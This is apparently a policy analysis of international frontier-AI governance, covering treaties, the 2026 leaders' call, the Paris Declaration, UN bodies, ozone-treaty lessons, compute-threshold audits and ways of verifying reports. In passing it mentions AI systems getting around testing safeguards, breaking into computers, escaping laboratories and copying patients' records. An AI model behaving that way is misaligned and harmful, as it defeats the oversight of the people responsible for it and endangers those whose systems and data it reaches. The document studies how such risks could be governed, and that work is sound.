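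A more ordinary danger is that the new channel could lapse, as the Geneva talks did after one change of administration. It has no publicly named staff to keep it running through the next one. Each government could name an office and exchange a test message without revealing anything about its models, so the AI race would be a poor explanation for a long delay in taking even these steps.

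## Treaties open to many states

Most governments are not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing, even though an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California could enter hospital computers in Nairobi as easily as in Chengdu. They can seek influence through treaties open to many states. The Council of Europe has finished one on AI. At the United Nations, governments have so far produced a joint appeal, a scientific panel, a forum for discussion and the idea of a convention.

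### A human rights treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its committee on AI began work in April 2022 and agreed on the text of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in March 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding.

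The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a human rights treaty with few duties specific to frontier AI. Governments that join must make sure that the use of AI respects dignity, equality and privacy. They must also make someone accountable for harm and give people a way to complain when an AI system has significantly affected their rights. They must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention has no compute threshold, no right of access for outside testers, no duty to warn another state of an incident and no requirement that governments know what their largest developers are training.

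The duties also vary with who is using the system and for what purpose:

| Activity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| A welfare office uses AI to decide on benefits | Apply all of the convention's principles |
| A company sells a chatbot to the public | Address the risks, either by applying the principles or by other measures |
| A company trains a model it has not released | Almost nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
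| An intelligence agency uses AI to choose whom to watch | Nothing under the convention, though other human rights law still applies |
| An army uses AI to select targets | Nothing, because national defence is outside the treaty |

Several of the AI incidents of 2026 began during internal tests, so the exemption for unreleased models covers much of what worries governments about frontier AI. The exemption has an exception for risky testing, which might apply to an agent that copied patients' records. Even if it did, each government would decide what the convention required of a private laboratory.

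### What the American signature cost

The committee's first public draft, from January 2023, covered AI systems that either public bodies or private companies were responsible for, and exempted only national defence. The United States wanted to limit the treaty to public authorities and let each government choose whether to include companies. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported in January 2024 that the European Commission was preparing to oppose this and wanted the treaty to cover companies by default.

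The final text is a compromise. Every party must address the risks that private companies create, but it may choose between applying the convention's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. One state could therefore impose every principle on its developers while another relied on its existing consumer law. Both would comply, so the first would have no grounds for demanding more from the second.

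The exemption for national security is harder to trace to one government. EU members had obtained a similar exemption in the AI Act, so the Americans were probably not alone in wanting it. The convention still requires exempted activities to respect international law and democratic institutions, but a party need not report on them, so other parties would have trouble checking compliance.

The parties can check on one another mainly through reports. Each must report to the Conference of the Parties, their regular meeting, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report explains what the government has done about public authorities and private companies. The parties have no right to inspect one another, and they are to settle disputes by negotiation. Members of the Council of Europe also answer to the European Court of Human Rights under a separate treaty. An American with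 a complaint about an AI system has no comparable court outside the United States.

The concessions won signatures from the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU on the first day, and from Canada and Japan in February 2025. But in the autumn of 2025, a year after the signing ceremony, none of the signatories had ratified the convention, so it was not in force. The Biden administration had signed for the United States less than five months before leaving office, and its successor opposes global regulation of AI.

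Negotiators thus permanently weakened the treaty to satisfy the United States, which may never join it. They could hardly have foreseen this in March 2024, and a stricter treaty without the Americans would have added little for EU members, which already had the AI Act. The convention can at least take effect without the United States, since it needs only five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, cannot take effect until nine more of the 44 states it lists ratify it.

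### The leaders' call of September 2026

Finland and Norway made the most prominent proposal at the United Nations. They launched their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026, after AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computers.

Reports differ on how many joined the call. The published list has 22 names. Two of them, President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, are from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the call began with 20 countries and the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same count. Hindustan Times (2026) correctly gives the number of leaders as 22. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries and the Commission,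 perhaps by counting Finland twice.

The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also said UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

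The leaders asked only that UN members explore an institution, and they did not specify any thresholds, though some reports described the call as a demand for binding international oversight. They also addressed the request for "mandatory" testing to companies, although an authority would have to require the testing for it to be mandatory. Most of the signatories have no frontier developer to regulate, so they could promise to support strict testing while giving up little, though some could require it of foreign firms that sell in their markets.

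The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. Stanciuc notes that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Governments may stay out of an appeal because they disagree with it, because they prefer a forum they lead or because nobody consulted them in time, so a government's absence from the list is weak evidence of what it would accept. France endorsed the call within weeks. By 28 October eleven more countries had done so, bringing the total to 31.

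### From the call to the Paris Declaration

Nine states signed a longer text in Paris on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

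The declaration cites the September call, but its signatories changed some of the requests:

| Subject | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Align classifications, share timely information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
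| New institution | Explore one that can set standards and enable verification | No mention |
| Stopping a model | No mention | Developers implement mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training |
| Whistleblowers | No mention | Governments offer secure and confidential channels |

The wording on testing is probably softer because the companies, which would have to submit to the tests, were present. In exchange, the governments obtained a promise about shutdown that applies during training and internal use, stages the Council of Europe convention barely addresses. The companies also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but where authorities set or recognise none, the companies have nothing to comply with. Like the Seoul commitments, the declaration creates no body to rule on breaches.

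### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than the call in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September. He said governments must explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", but did not offer a draft or a timetable. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) compares the proposed convention to the UN climate convention. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

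He thought it was "too late to call for a halt" because two superpowers were competing and frontier companies faced huge financial incentives. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways for humans to intervene. An institution might set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does for telecommunications, and carry out verification, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. These jobs are very different, because a government can adopt a telecommunications standard without admitting foreigners, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors into the country.

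Balakrishnan named a lack of trust as the basic obstacle. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he suggested that governments start with scientific cooperation, even while they disagree about rules. They could build a shared understanding of capabilities, make their tests comparable and find ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders. In The Straits Times' *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, he later cited the UN working group on cybersecurity that Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025 as proof that a divided world can still reach consensus. That group worked mainly on voluntary norms, however, so its success is a better precedent for shared incident categories than for limits on developers.

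Singapore next proposed something much smaller than a treaty. On 28 October, at an online meeting that Stubb and Støre held with 22 countries and the Commission, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, and then on how to exchange it securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he modelled the scheme on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Wong pointed out that governments learn about frontier models mostly from developers, although hospitals, banks and ministries that use the models also see failures. Reports from these users would give governments evidence that no developer controls.

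Participation in the AI incident reporting pilot would be voluntary, and small groups of countries from different regions would lead it. Wong said he preferred this to starting with an "elaborate new international architecture" (CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). Two weeks earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had argued that governments could not share incident reports through "ad hoc arrangements". He favoured a multilateral framework for managing AI risks that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had proposed in September (The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*).

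A pilot could begin within months and would show which categories people actually use, but it would depend on members continuing to send reports that embarrass their own companies or agencies. A permanent UN body would be harder to abandon, but governments would first have to agree that the UN should have the job, and they do not yet agree on that.

### The UN's panel and dialogue, and China's organisation

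In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, and limited both to non-military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not tell governments what policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and researchers, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. By September 2026 the panel had published its first thematic brief, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to its work, the Egyptian news site Elbalad reports.

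Neither body can test a model, demand information from a company or decide that a state has broken a rule. A treaty would still need something like them, because smaller countries have few experts of their own, and governments are unlikely to agree on a limit if they cannot agree on how dangerous a model is. But the panel has to rely on published research and whatever developers choose to reveal, and the models it studied may no longer be at the frontier by the time its members agree on a summary.

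In July 2025 Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, announced a plan for a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. It would help countries align their development strategies and technical standards, with particular attention to poorer countries. The plan offers many governments access to the technology, which Western safety proposals mostly lack. Li also spoke of the need to balance development and security, but the plan did not set limits on frontier models. A headquarters in Shanghai would give China some of the advantages that OpenAI's plan for common standards would give the United States.

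The consensus of August 2025 had broken down by 24 November 2026, when a committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue. Russian media report 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to the Russian site 72news, while the United States and the EU objected. The full assembly is due to vote in December.

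The disagreement was largely about who gets the technology. The draft, which Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored, would widen developing countries' access to AI and oppose a few companies and states monopolising it. Technology sharing drew the strongest Western resistance, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said, according to the Russian technology site CNews. He is not a neutral source, and some governments may have voted against Russia as much as against the text. Even so, 79 votes suggest that many states want access at least as much as safeguards.

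The two leading AI powers also disagree at the UN. At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. In October the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions". But China can back a central role for the UN without saying whether its own developers would have to admit inspectors.

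### How the ozone treaties grew stricter

Supporters of a framework convention can point to the treaties on the ozone layer, which absorbs most harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. By the early 1980s, countries including Finland, Norway, Sweden, Canada and the United States wanted international controls. The European Community, whose companies were major producers, preferred a cap on production capacity that would have required little immediate change.

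The two camps could not settle this before they met in Vienna in March 1985, so they signed a convention without limits on CFCs. Governments promised to take appropriate measures against harm to the ozone layer, cooperate in research and exchange information, and they gave themselves the power to adopt protocols. They also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol on CFCs, aiming to finish it in 1987. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

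The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Parties had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80 percent of those levels from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze their consumption of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay the controls by ten years.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it costly to stay outside the treaty. From 1990, parties could not import the controlled substances from non-members unless those countries showed that they complied anyway. The parties also planned to restrict products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country saves 3 units by continuing to use CFCs but loses trade worth 10 units multiplied by members' share of the world market. If that share is 20 percent, the country loses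 2 units and does better to stay out. At 40 percent, it loses 4 and does better to join. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this threat largely removed the incentive to free-ride. Once most countries had joined, members rarely needed to carry out the threat.

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987, even though it gave developing countries extra time to comply. In London in 1990, the parties set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They planned $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries were explicitly paying for participation, and the cost was small compared with the damage that two large, growing users of CFCs could have done.

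The parties could also tighten the protocol quickly. A qualified majority could change the size and timing of cuts for substances already listed, and the change normally bound every party six months after formal notice, without new ratifications. In London the parties used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Adding a new substance required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. Every UN member has since joined both treaties.

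### Staged duties for AI

The Montreal Protocol came thirty months after the Vienna Convention, and the first freeze began more than four years after Vienna. That is more than seven times as long as the lead that Finke says American models have over Chinese ones. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected similarly to the September call, saying that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on undisturbed. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws now and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

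Enforcing existing laws need not delay a new treaty, since different officials do the two jobs. But Spielkamp's approach depends on the US government as much as a treaty does, because European authorities can fine an American company that sells in Europe but have little power over one that keeps its most dangerous model in the United States.

The adjustment procedure suits the speed of AI better than the framework itself does. An AI protocol could let a technical committee change a compute threshold or a list of required tests every six months, and leave new kinds of duty to the slower amendment process. But each adjustment in London moved towards a goal that everyone understood, zero CFCs. With AI, a lower threshold might ban a harmless model and a higher one might permit a dangerous one, and experts would disagree about which mistake they were making. A government with large developers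 would hesitate to let a majority of other governments change the threshold.

A framework convention also does not guarantee that a protocol will follow or that it will work. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect only in 2005 and never included the United States. It helped the ozone negotiators that a handful of companies made most CFCs and that some could profit from selling substitutes. Du Pont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Frontier AI companies are also few, but a developer has no substitute to sell if a treaty forbids its next model.

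The absence of the leading states is a more serious problem than speed. Finland and Norway, which launched the call in 2026, were also early advocates of controls on CFCs, but in the 1980s the United States was on their side and could threaten trade restrictions. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once eleven countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A similar rule based on AI computing power would keep small states from being bound while the largest developers were not. It would also give the United States a veto, because American companies almost certainly control more than a third of that computing power.

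Countries that don't lead in AI can still offer or withhold access to their markets. Trager's proposal to restrict trade with uncertified states resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. For example, an American company might earn 60 billion dollars a year, a quarter of it in member countries. If testing cost 100 million dollars and delayed sales there by a month, the company would lose at most 1.35 billion in the first year, compared with 15 billion if it left those markets. It would probably agree to the tests. But members would also suffer if it left, because many of their firms and hospitals would lose tools they could not easily replace. CFC users, by contrast, had other suppliers and, before long, other chemicals.

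Restricting market access also affects only what a company sells. A developer could keep its strongest model for internal research, and treaty members would have no sale to block, even though an agent might still escape. The same applies to a government that uses a model for intelligence or war.

Adding treaty duties in stages suits some parts of AI safety better than others. Common incident categories and comparable tests are useful to the states that adopt them even if the United States and China do not join, and both are likely to improve with practice. But limits on training bind almost nobody if only countries without frontier developers accept them, and a later protocol cannot correct this unless the governments that stayed out change their minds.

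A framework convention might make it easier for a newly willing government to cooperate, because a text, a secretariat and tested methods would already be in place. The ozone negotiators had a convention ready when alarming evidence arrived from Antarctica, but they also had two years to respond, since CFCs build up in the atmosphere over decades. After a severe AI accident, governments might have to act within days, and a convention that held only principles would give them little guidance or authority. Its negotiators would need to agree in advance on at least a few emergency rules, such as whom to notify and who may order a system to shut down, but could leave the numerical limits for later.

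## A treaty triggered by training compute, and how reports would be checked

The treaties open to many states hardly regulate the training of frontier models. After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues outline a treaty that would regulate it directly, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A developer could train a model above a compute threshold unless public auditors found its risks unacceptable. Frontier development would continue under supervision, whereas Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement to halt dangerous advances until developers can proceed safely.

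### What the treaty would require

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let national AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate training compute, and revise both as the technology changed. They could also add other measures alongside compute, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Scholefield and colleagues think it can be effective only if both the United States and China join.

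Training a model above the threshold would bring three kinds of audit:

| Audit | What the auditors examine | Who conducts it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control, through tests and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | Safety institutes or other public bodies |
| Security | Protection of the model, its code and its data against theft | Accredited private firms |
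| Governance | Risk procedures, emergency plans and the staff's attitude to safety | Accredited private firms |

Auditors can test a model with different degrees of access. With black-box access, they can only send it questions and read the answers, as an ordinary user does. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain it slightly. Grey-box access lies in between. The treaty calls for grey- or white-box access, so public bodies with security clearances would do this testing. The governance audit draws on the work of IAEA teams that visit nuclear plants, read documents and interview staff about how they understand risk.

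The institutes would test each model during development, at intervals they approve. They could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risks stay below set limits. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure its development paused.

The outline does not specify how long a pause may last, what evidence would end it or whether the developer may appeal. These details matter because a pause is expensive. A company with 10,000 idle chips that it could rent out for $2 an hour each would lose $480,000 a day. It would press for a quick second audit and probably complain to its government.

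The institutes may also disagree. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise one another's results. An American institute would decide whether an American model could continue, and Chinese officials would have to accept its decision. Even friendly institutes have scored the same model differently, but the outline has no voting rule or arbitrator to settle such disagreements.

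Auditors also need money and legal powers. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Yet the American institute has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for the British one. US federal law does not specifically require companies to report dangerous capabilities. China's government has broad authority over its technology companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role during development. The United States and China would therefore need new laws before an institute could demand to test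 a half-trained model.

### One training run under several rules

A compute report gives the figures from which an institute can calculate whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the developer achieved 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is

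10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this run is about half as large again. Its legal treatment would vary greatly from one proposal to the next:

| Proposal | Relevant threshold (FLOP) | Result for a run of 3.1 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | Only a multinational consortium may train the model |
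| Trager and others | 10^24 | The developer needs a licence |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Nobody may train the model |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | The developer may continue only if tests allow it |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, if set at 10^25 | 10^25 | The developer owes all three audits |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, if set at 10^26 | 10^26 | The developer owes no audit |

If the treaty set its threshold at 10^25 operations, the run would cross it on day 29. If the institutes chose to test the model after every 10^25 operations, they would do so on about days 29, 58 and 87, and could order a pause at any of these points. If the threshold were 10^26, the run would reach only 31 percent of it.

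In both cases, a cloud company that rented out the chips would have to identify its customer and report how much compute the customer used, because the outline does not tie these duties to the threshold. At 10^26, officials would therefore learn that the run had taken place but would have no right under the treaty to test the model.

The choice of threshold also affects how much of the report an inspector must check. Even at full speed, these chips could perform only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so the inspector could use the number and type of chips and the dates to confirm that the run was below 10^26. With a threshold of 10^25, the inspector would also have to check the chips' rate of use, because the run would stay below the threshold only if they averaged less than 13 percent of their rated speed. Developers may object to disclosing this rate, because a high one is a sign of good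 engineering that competitors would like to know about.

The institutes would also have to define what counts as training. A shorter run on the same chips might use 8.6 × 10^24 operations in 25 days of main training and 3.5 × 10^24 in 10 days of refinement. The model is below 10^25 if only the main training counts and above it if both do. Two countries that used different definitions could accuse each other of cheating even if both had reported honestly.

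### Where earlier proposals agree and disagree

Scholefield and colleagues found broad support for using training compute as a first filter, revising the threshold as algorithms improve, and testing models above it. Many proposals also require protection against theft. The proposals differ on the number of thresholds. Several would reserve the largest runs for a joint international laboratory, but the Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives such a laboratory no exemption, so it would face the same audits as a company.

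Some proposals would use other measures alongside compute. PauseAI includes the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and whether the developer expects the model to be more capable than GPT-4, although it admits that capabilities are hard to predict. Heim and Koessler prefer compute because outsiders can monitor it more easily than parameters.

Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He wants regulators to design tests convincing enough that the public would accept a pause based on the results. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe, as companies must in other dangerous industries. They concede that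 no developer can yet fully explain how its model reaches its conclusions.

The treaty comes closer to Miotti and Wasil's position, because the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable. But the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage at a reactor below 1 in 10,000 a year. AI auditors have no accepted way to calculate such a figure, so a decision to pause would rest largely on expert judgement. A government whose leading company had to stop could dispute the judgement of foreign experts much more easily than a measured breach of a numerical limit.

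### Why the threshold would have to move

Suppose algorithms improve so that developers need half as much compute each year to reach a given capability. A model equal to the one above would take 1.6 × 10^25 operations after one year and 7.8 × 10^24 after two. By then it would fall below a threshold of 10^25, though it would be just as dangerous. To keep covering the same capabilities, the institutes would have to lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^24 by the end of the second year.

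Belfield expected governments to move the number in the other direction, raising the threshold from 10^26 over time so that it continued to cover only a few frontier systems. In 2024 he thought a run of 2 × 10^29, which is 2,000 times larger, was possible by 2030. By then a fixed threshold would cover many models far behind the frontier. Governments should raise the number if they mainly want to supervise the leaders, and lower it if they want to supervise every model able to do a certain kind of harm. The second approach covers more developers every year, including small ones for whom an audit is expensive.

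Revising the threshold can also upset the balance between the parties. If the largest American training runs used 10^27 operations and the largest Chinese ones 10^26, a threshold of 5 × 10^26 would subject only American developers to audits, while one of 5 × 10^25 would subject developers in both countries to them. Letting technical institutes set the threshold would allow faster changes than renegotiating the treaty, but the governments would have good reason to tell their institutes how to vote.

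### What a verifier has to establish

The figure of 3.1 × 10^25 in the example is only the developer's claim. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that companies' own reports do not replace outside oversight. Mark Daley writes in War on the Rocks that computing resources are the easiest thing to monitor, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require operators to produce usage logs.

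Baker and colleagues split each of their two verification tasks into two parts. For declared work, a verifier must confirm that the developer produced the model as claimed, and that its test results and other stated properties are genuine. For undeclared work, the verifier must account for all the computing time of the chips in known data centres, and establish that there are no large hidden data centres.

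Inspectors can rule out an undeclared run above 10^25 operations by accounting for enough of the chips' time. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 800,000 of them, the remaining 100,000 could supply only 8.6 × 10^24 operations at full speed, too few for such a run. Inspectors need to account for about 87 percent of the chips' time to rule out such a run over one quarter, and about 97 percent to rule it out over a whole year.

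The timing of reports matters as much as their accuracy. A quarterly report on a 90-day training run arrives when the model is finished, and by then nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A verifier who monitored the chips' activity continuously could raise the alarm around day 29, early enough for a pause to help.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

The joint American, Chinese and international paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) divides verification into three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The same categories roughly fit the methods in two earlier, more technical reports, one by Baker and colleagues and the other by Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

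**Oversight.** Of the ways to check reports, inspections could begin soonest. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none left the building. This would establish where the chips were, but not what they were computing. The visits would also show foreign inspectors the location, size and layout of each site, much as nuclear inspections would have exposed Soviet territory. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could reveal almost any kind of violation, because they draw on what staff know about models, chips and working practices. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the outcome depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

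A developer may be able to prove a claim about its work without handing over the model. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. The article appears on the website of Tsinghua University's security centre, so the idea has support in China as well as the West.

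In one version, the verifier repeats randomly chosen segments of the declared training and compares the results. If 5 percent of the segments were false, and repeating a false segment always exposed it, sixty checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the verifier needs the developer's code and data to do this, so both governments would have to trust a shared data centre not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

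A related method checks test results. Some chips have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that can run only software both sides have approved. A foreign institute could test a model there and learn its score without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the confidential test questions. The institute could also confirm that the developer later released the same model. It would not learn about anything the test did not measure, even if the chip were perfectly secure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this method soon but doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a determined government.

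Other methods rely on devices in or around the chips. A chip could prove its approximate location by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five thousandths of a second is at most 750 kilometres from the server. This reveals the chip's general area, but not which building it is in or what it is computing. This method would require new chips, or an extra processor beside existing ones, with strong protection for the secret key that identifies each chip.

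Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips have to exchange large amounts of data about how the model is changing, while a chatbot's answers contain very little data. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could therefore serve users efficiently but contribute little to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code, and the limit would probably require only small changes to existing technology. This is one of the more attractive options for a cautious government, though it suits only chips that a company is willing to set aside for running finished models.

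Baker and colleagues arrange such methods in six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The entries on disclosure below follow from how each method works:

| Layer | What it can establish | What the other side may learn | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What a chip has been running | Little, if the analysis of its logs stays confidential | Some versions common; unsolved problems against a hostile state |
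| Network taps between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Sensitive model data, unless a trusted computer does the analysis | Needs development; may fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work explains the chips' total activity | Patterns of use; code and data if the verifier repeats the work | Needs development; may fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about and report | Whatever the programme allows staff to disclose | Ready to start |
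| Interviews with staff | Any violation that answers reveal | Possibly unrelated technical secrets | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Anything the agency discovers | Possible without the other side's consent |

Combining layers helps because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose three layers each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation within a year. If their failures are independent, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one detects it. Governments could therefore start with several imperfect methods instead of waiting for a single excellent one.

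The methods that governments could use now generally require the inspected country to tolerate visitors, informants or spies, while those designed to protect its secrets still need engineering work. Scher and Thiergart accept this trade-off, arguing that physical access can often substitute for missing technology if leaders want an agreement badly enough. They assume that leaders do, but the announcements from Washington and Beijing in 2026 give little sign of it.

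Researchers are fairly optimistic about verification technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure device for existing chips in less than two years, but warned that most of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research. More than a year after the Oxford report, Shih and colleagues still describe mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing.

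Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the devices. A chip that can report how it is used might let someone other than its owner shut it down. They suggest limiting verification to operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exclude university laboratories. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government could not disable another's data centre by itself.

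### Chips in return for safeguards

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives governments few reasons to join beyond reducing risk. Belfield proposes that states accept oversight of their frontier developers in exchange for access to advanced chips.

His plan begins with national rules. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, and might later need to submit a risk assessment and obtain approval. They would also have to improve their security, open their data centres to audits and pass independent tests before releasing a model. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run.

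An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would then certify national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The parties would first give each chip an identity number in a common registry, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Some of this could start early, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out checks for American export controls that officials could introduce in about a year.

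Chips are a strong inducement because few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of nuclear-related equipment under export controls. The inducement also lasts because developers want new chips every few years, so a state that violated the rules would lose future deliveries even if it kept the chips it had.

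However, the exchange could entrench the countries already in the lead. Suppose the leader has a million advanced chips and a certified importer has 50,000. If both double their stock in a year, the ratio remains 20 to 1 and the gap grows from 950,000 chips to 1.9 million. The threat of losing access to chips also falls mainly on importers, since a country whose companies design them has little to fear. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Belfield models the agreement, likewise treats five nuclear-armed states differently from all other countries.

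Belfield's agency would also promote research and share benefits, and the leading states would need certified rules too. A country that imports chips might reasonably prefer a published process for obtaining them to the present system, in which the United States can change its export rules at any time. But Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint project. An importer that accepted inspections could then have enough chips to use advanced AI but no say in how others developed it.

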